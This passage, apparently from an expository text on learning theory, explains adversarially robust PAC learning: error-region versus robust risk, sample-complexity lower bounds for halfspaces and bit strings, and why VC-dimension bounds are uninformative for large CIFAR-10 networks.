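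None of these experiments tests the method suggested by the theorems, which is to train each member on a random subsample and use enough members for the vote to be reliable at every perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether this would reduce robust overfitting in practice. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each member in binomial bagging would train on only about 25,000. Halving the data changes only the constant in the bounds, but in experiments it may hurt performance more than voting helps.

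### When the correct label can change

The robust loss requires the classifier h to predict the label of the original input x at every point of U(x). Another definition requires h to predict the true label c(z) of each perturbed input z, so h errs when h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) call the probability of such an error the error-region risk in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*.

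The earlier threshold example shows the difference, with x uniform on [0, 1], the true boundary at 0.5 and a reach of 0.1.

| Learned threshold | Ordinary risk | Robust risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.201 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The threshold at 0.52 is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.52, but the adversary can move any point between 0.4 and 0.62 into that interval. All three thresholds are optimal under the robust loss, but only the exact threshold has low error-region risk, and no finite sample determines it exactly. So although the class has d = 1, no number of examples guarantees an error-region risk below 0.2.

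In high dimensions, an adversary can reach a tiny region of mistakes from almost everywhere. Diochnos and colleagues used this to prove an exponential lower bound for halfspaces with normally distributed inputs. Two halfspaces can differ on a region of probability 1/(100m), which m examples miss with probability at least 99%. When they miss it, the learner cannot tell which halfspace is the true one, so for one of the two, the learner's ordinary risk is at least 1/(200m) almost half the time. The adversary then moves inputs into the region of mistakes.

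Suppose p = 10,000, so that a typical input has length 100, and the adversary can move it by 10. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least a region can grow when we add all points within a given distance of it. It implies that the error-region risk can be at most 0.9 only if the ordinary risk is below about 1.4·10^-18, which takes more than 10^15 examples. In general, if the adversary can move inputs by a small share s of their typical length, the number of examples needed grows at least like 2^(as²p) for some constant a > 0.

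Robust learning can also be impossible when every input is a string of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classifiers, one that copies the first bit and one that copies the second. If these bits are always equal in the data, no sample can distinguish the classifiers, but flipping one bit makes them disagree. Every learner therefore has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 for at least one of them. More generally, the paper proves that, without assumptions on the distribution, a number of examples polynomial in the number of bits is enough only for trivial classes, which contain either one function or two that disagree on every input.

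The two losses agree when the true label is constant on U(x) for every x that occurs. Diochnos and colleagues expect this to hold for images and sounds when the changes are small enough. In that case, if H contains the true classifier, the problem is robustly realizable, and on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough under either definition.

### A benchmark that may be poor

In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the uniform bound is true but useless. A typical input lies at a distance of about 1 from the boundary of the true halfspace, and the adversary can move it by 10. Every halfspace in H therefore has a robust risk of almost 1, and a learner can match that without any data. The adversary's strength makes the sample complexity enormous under the error-region loss, but under the robust loss it instead raises R*, the lowest robust risk in H.

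Diochnos and colleagues pointed out that results about competing with the best robust classifier don't establish how good that classifier is. Nobody knows R* for image data. People recognise most slightly altered pictures, so some classifier must do well, but it need not belong to a given H. The risk is not zero even for people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes evidence that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool humans.

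In the first-order bound, a higher R* also raises the number of examples by a factor of about 1 + R*/ε. Suppose the best ordinary risk in H is 0 and the best robust risk is 0.1. With the same constants, the robust bound requires 11 times as many examples as the ordinary one to come within ε = 0.01 of the best risk. Adversarial robustness needs no more examples in the worst case when the best achievable risks are equal, but on real data an adversary usually raises the best achievable risk.

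### Networks with more weights than examples

For large networks, the bounds are too large to be useful. The VC dimension of a standard network is at least of the order of its number of weights. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2024 scaling study has 79 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If d is 79 million, the bound 60d/m is above 9 even with 500 million examples, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the smaller constant of about 18, the bound is still above 1. The theorems also assume two labels and independent examples, while CIFAR-10 has ten categories and synthetic images come from a model instead of the original distribution.

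Better constants would not solve the problem at 50,000 images. When d is far above m, the classical lower bound implies that every learner fails on some distribution, with or without an adversary. Yet networks classify ordinary test images well, so the images or the training procedure must have favourable properties that d does not measure. Equal worst-case rates do not determine whether these properties help as much against an adversary, and in the Gaussian model they help much less.

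Making the network smaller to reduce d may not help. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached lower robust test errors, although each still overfitted late in training. More and colleagues recount a result of Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that also favors larger models. For a broad family of distributions, fitting m training labels with a function that changes slowly takes at least on the order of m·p parameters, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10. A standard network of this size has a VC dimension thousands of times larger than its sample, so a useful guarantee for it would have to rest on something other than d.
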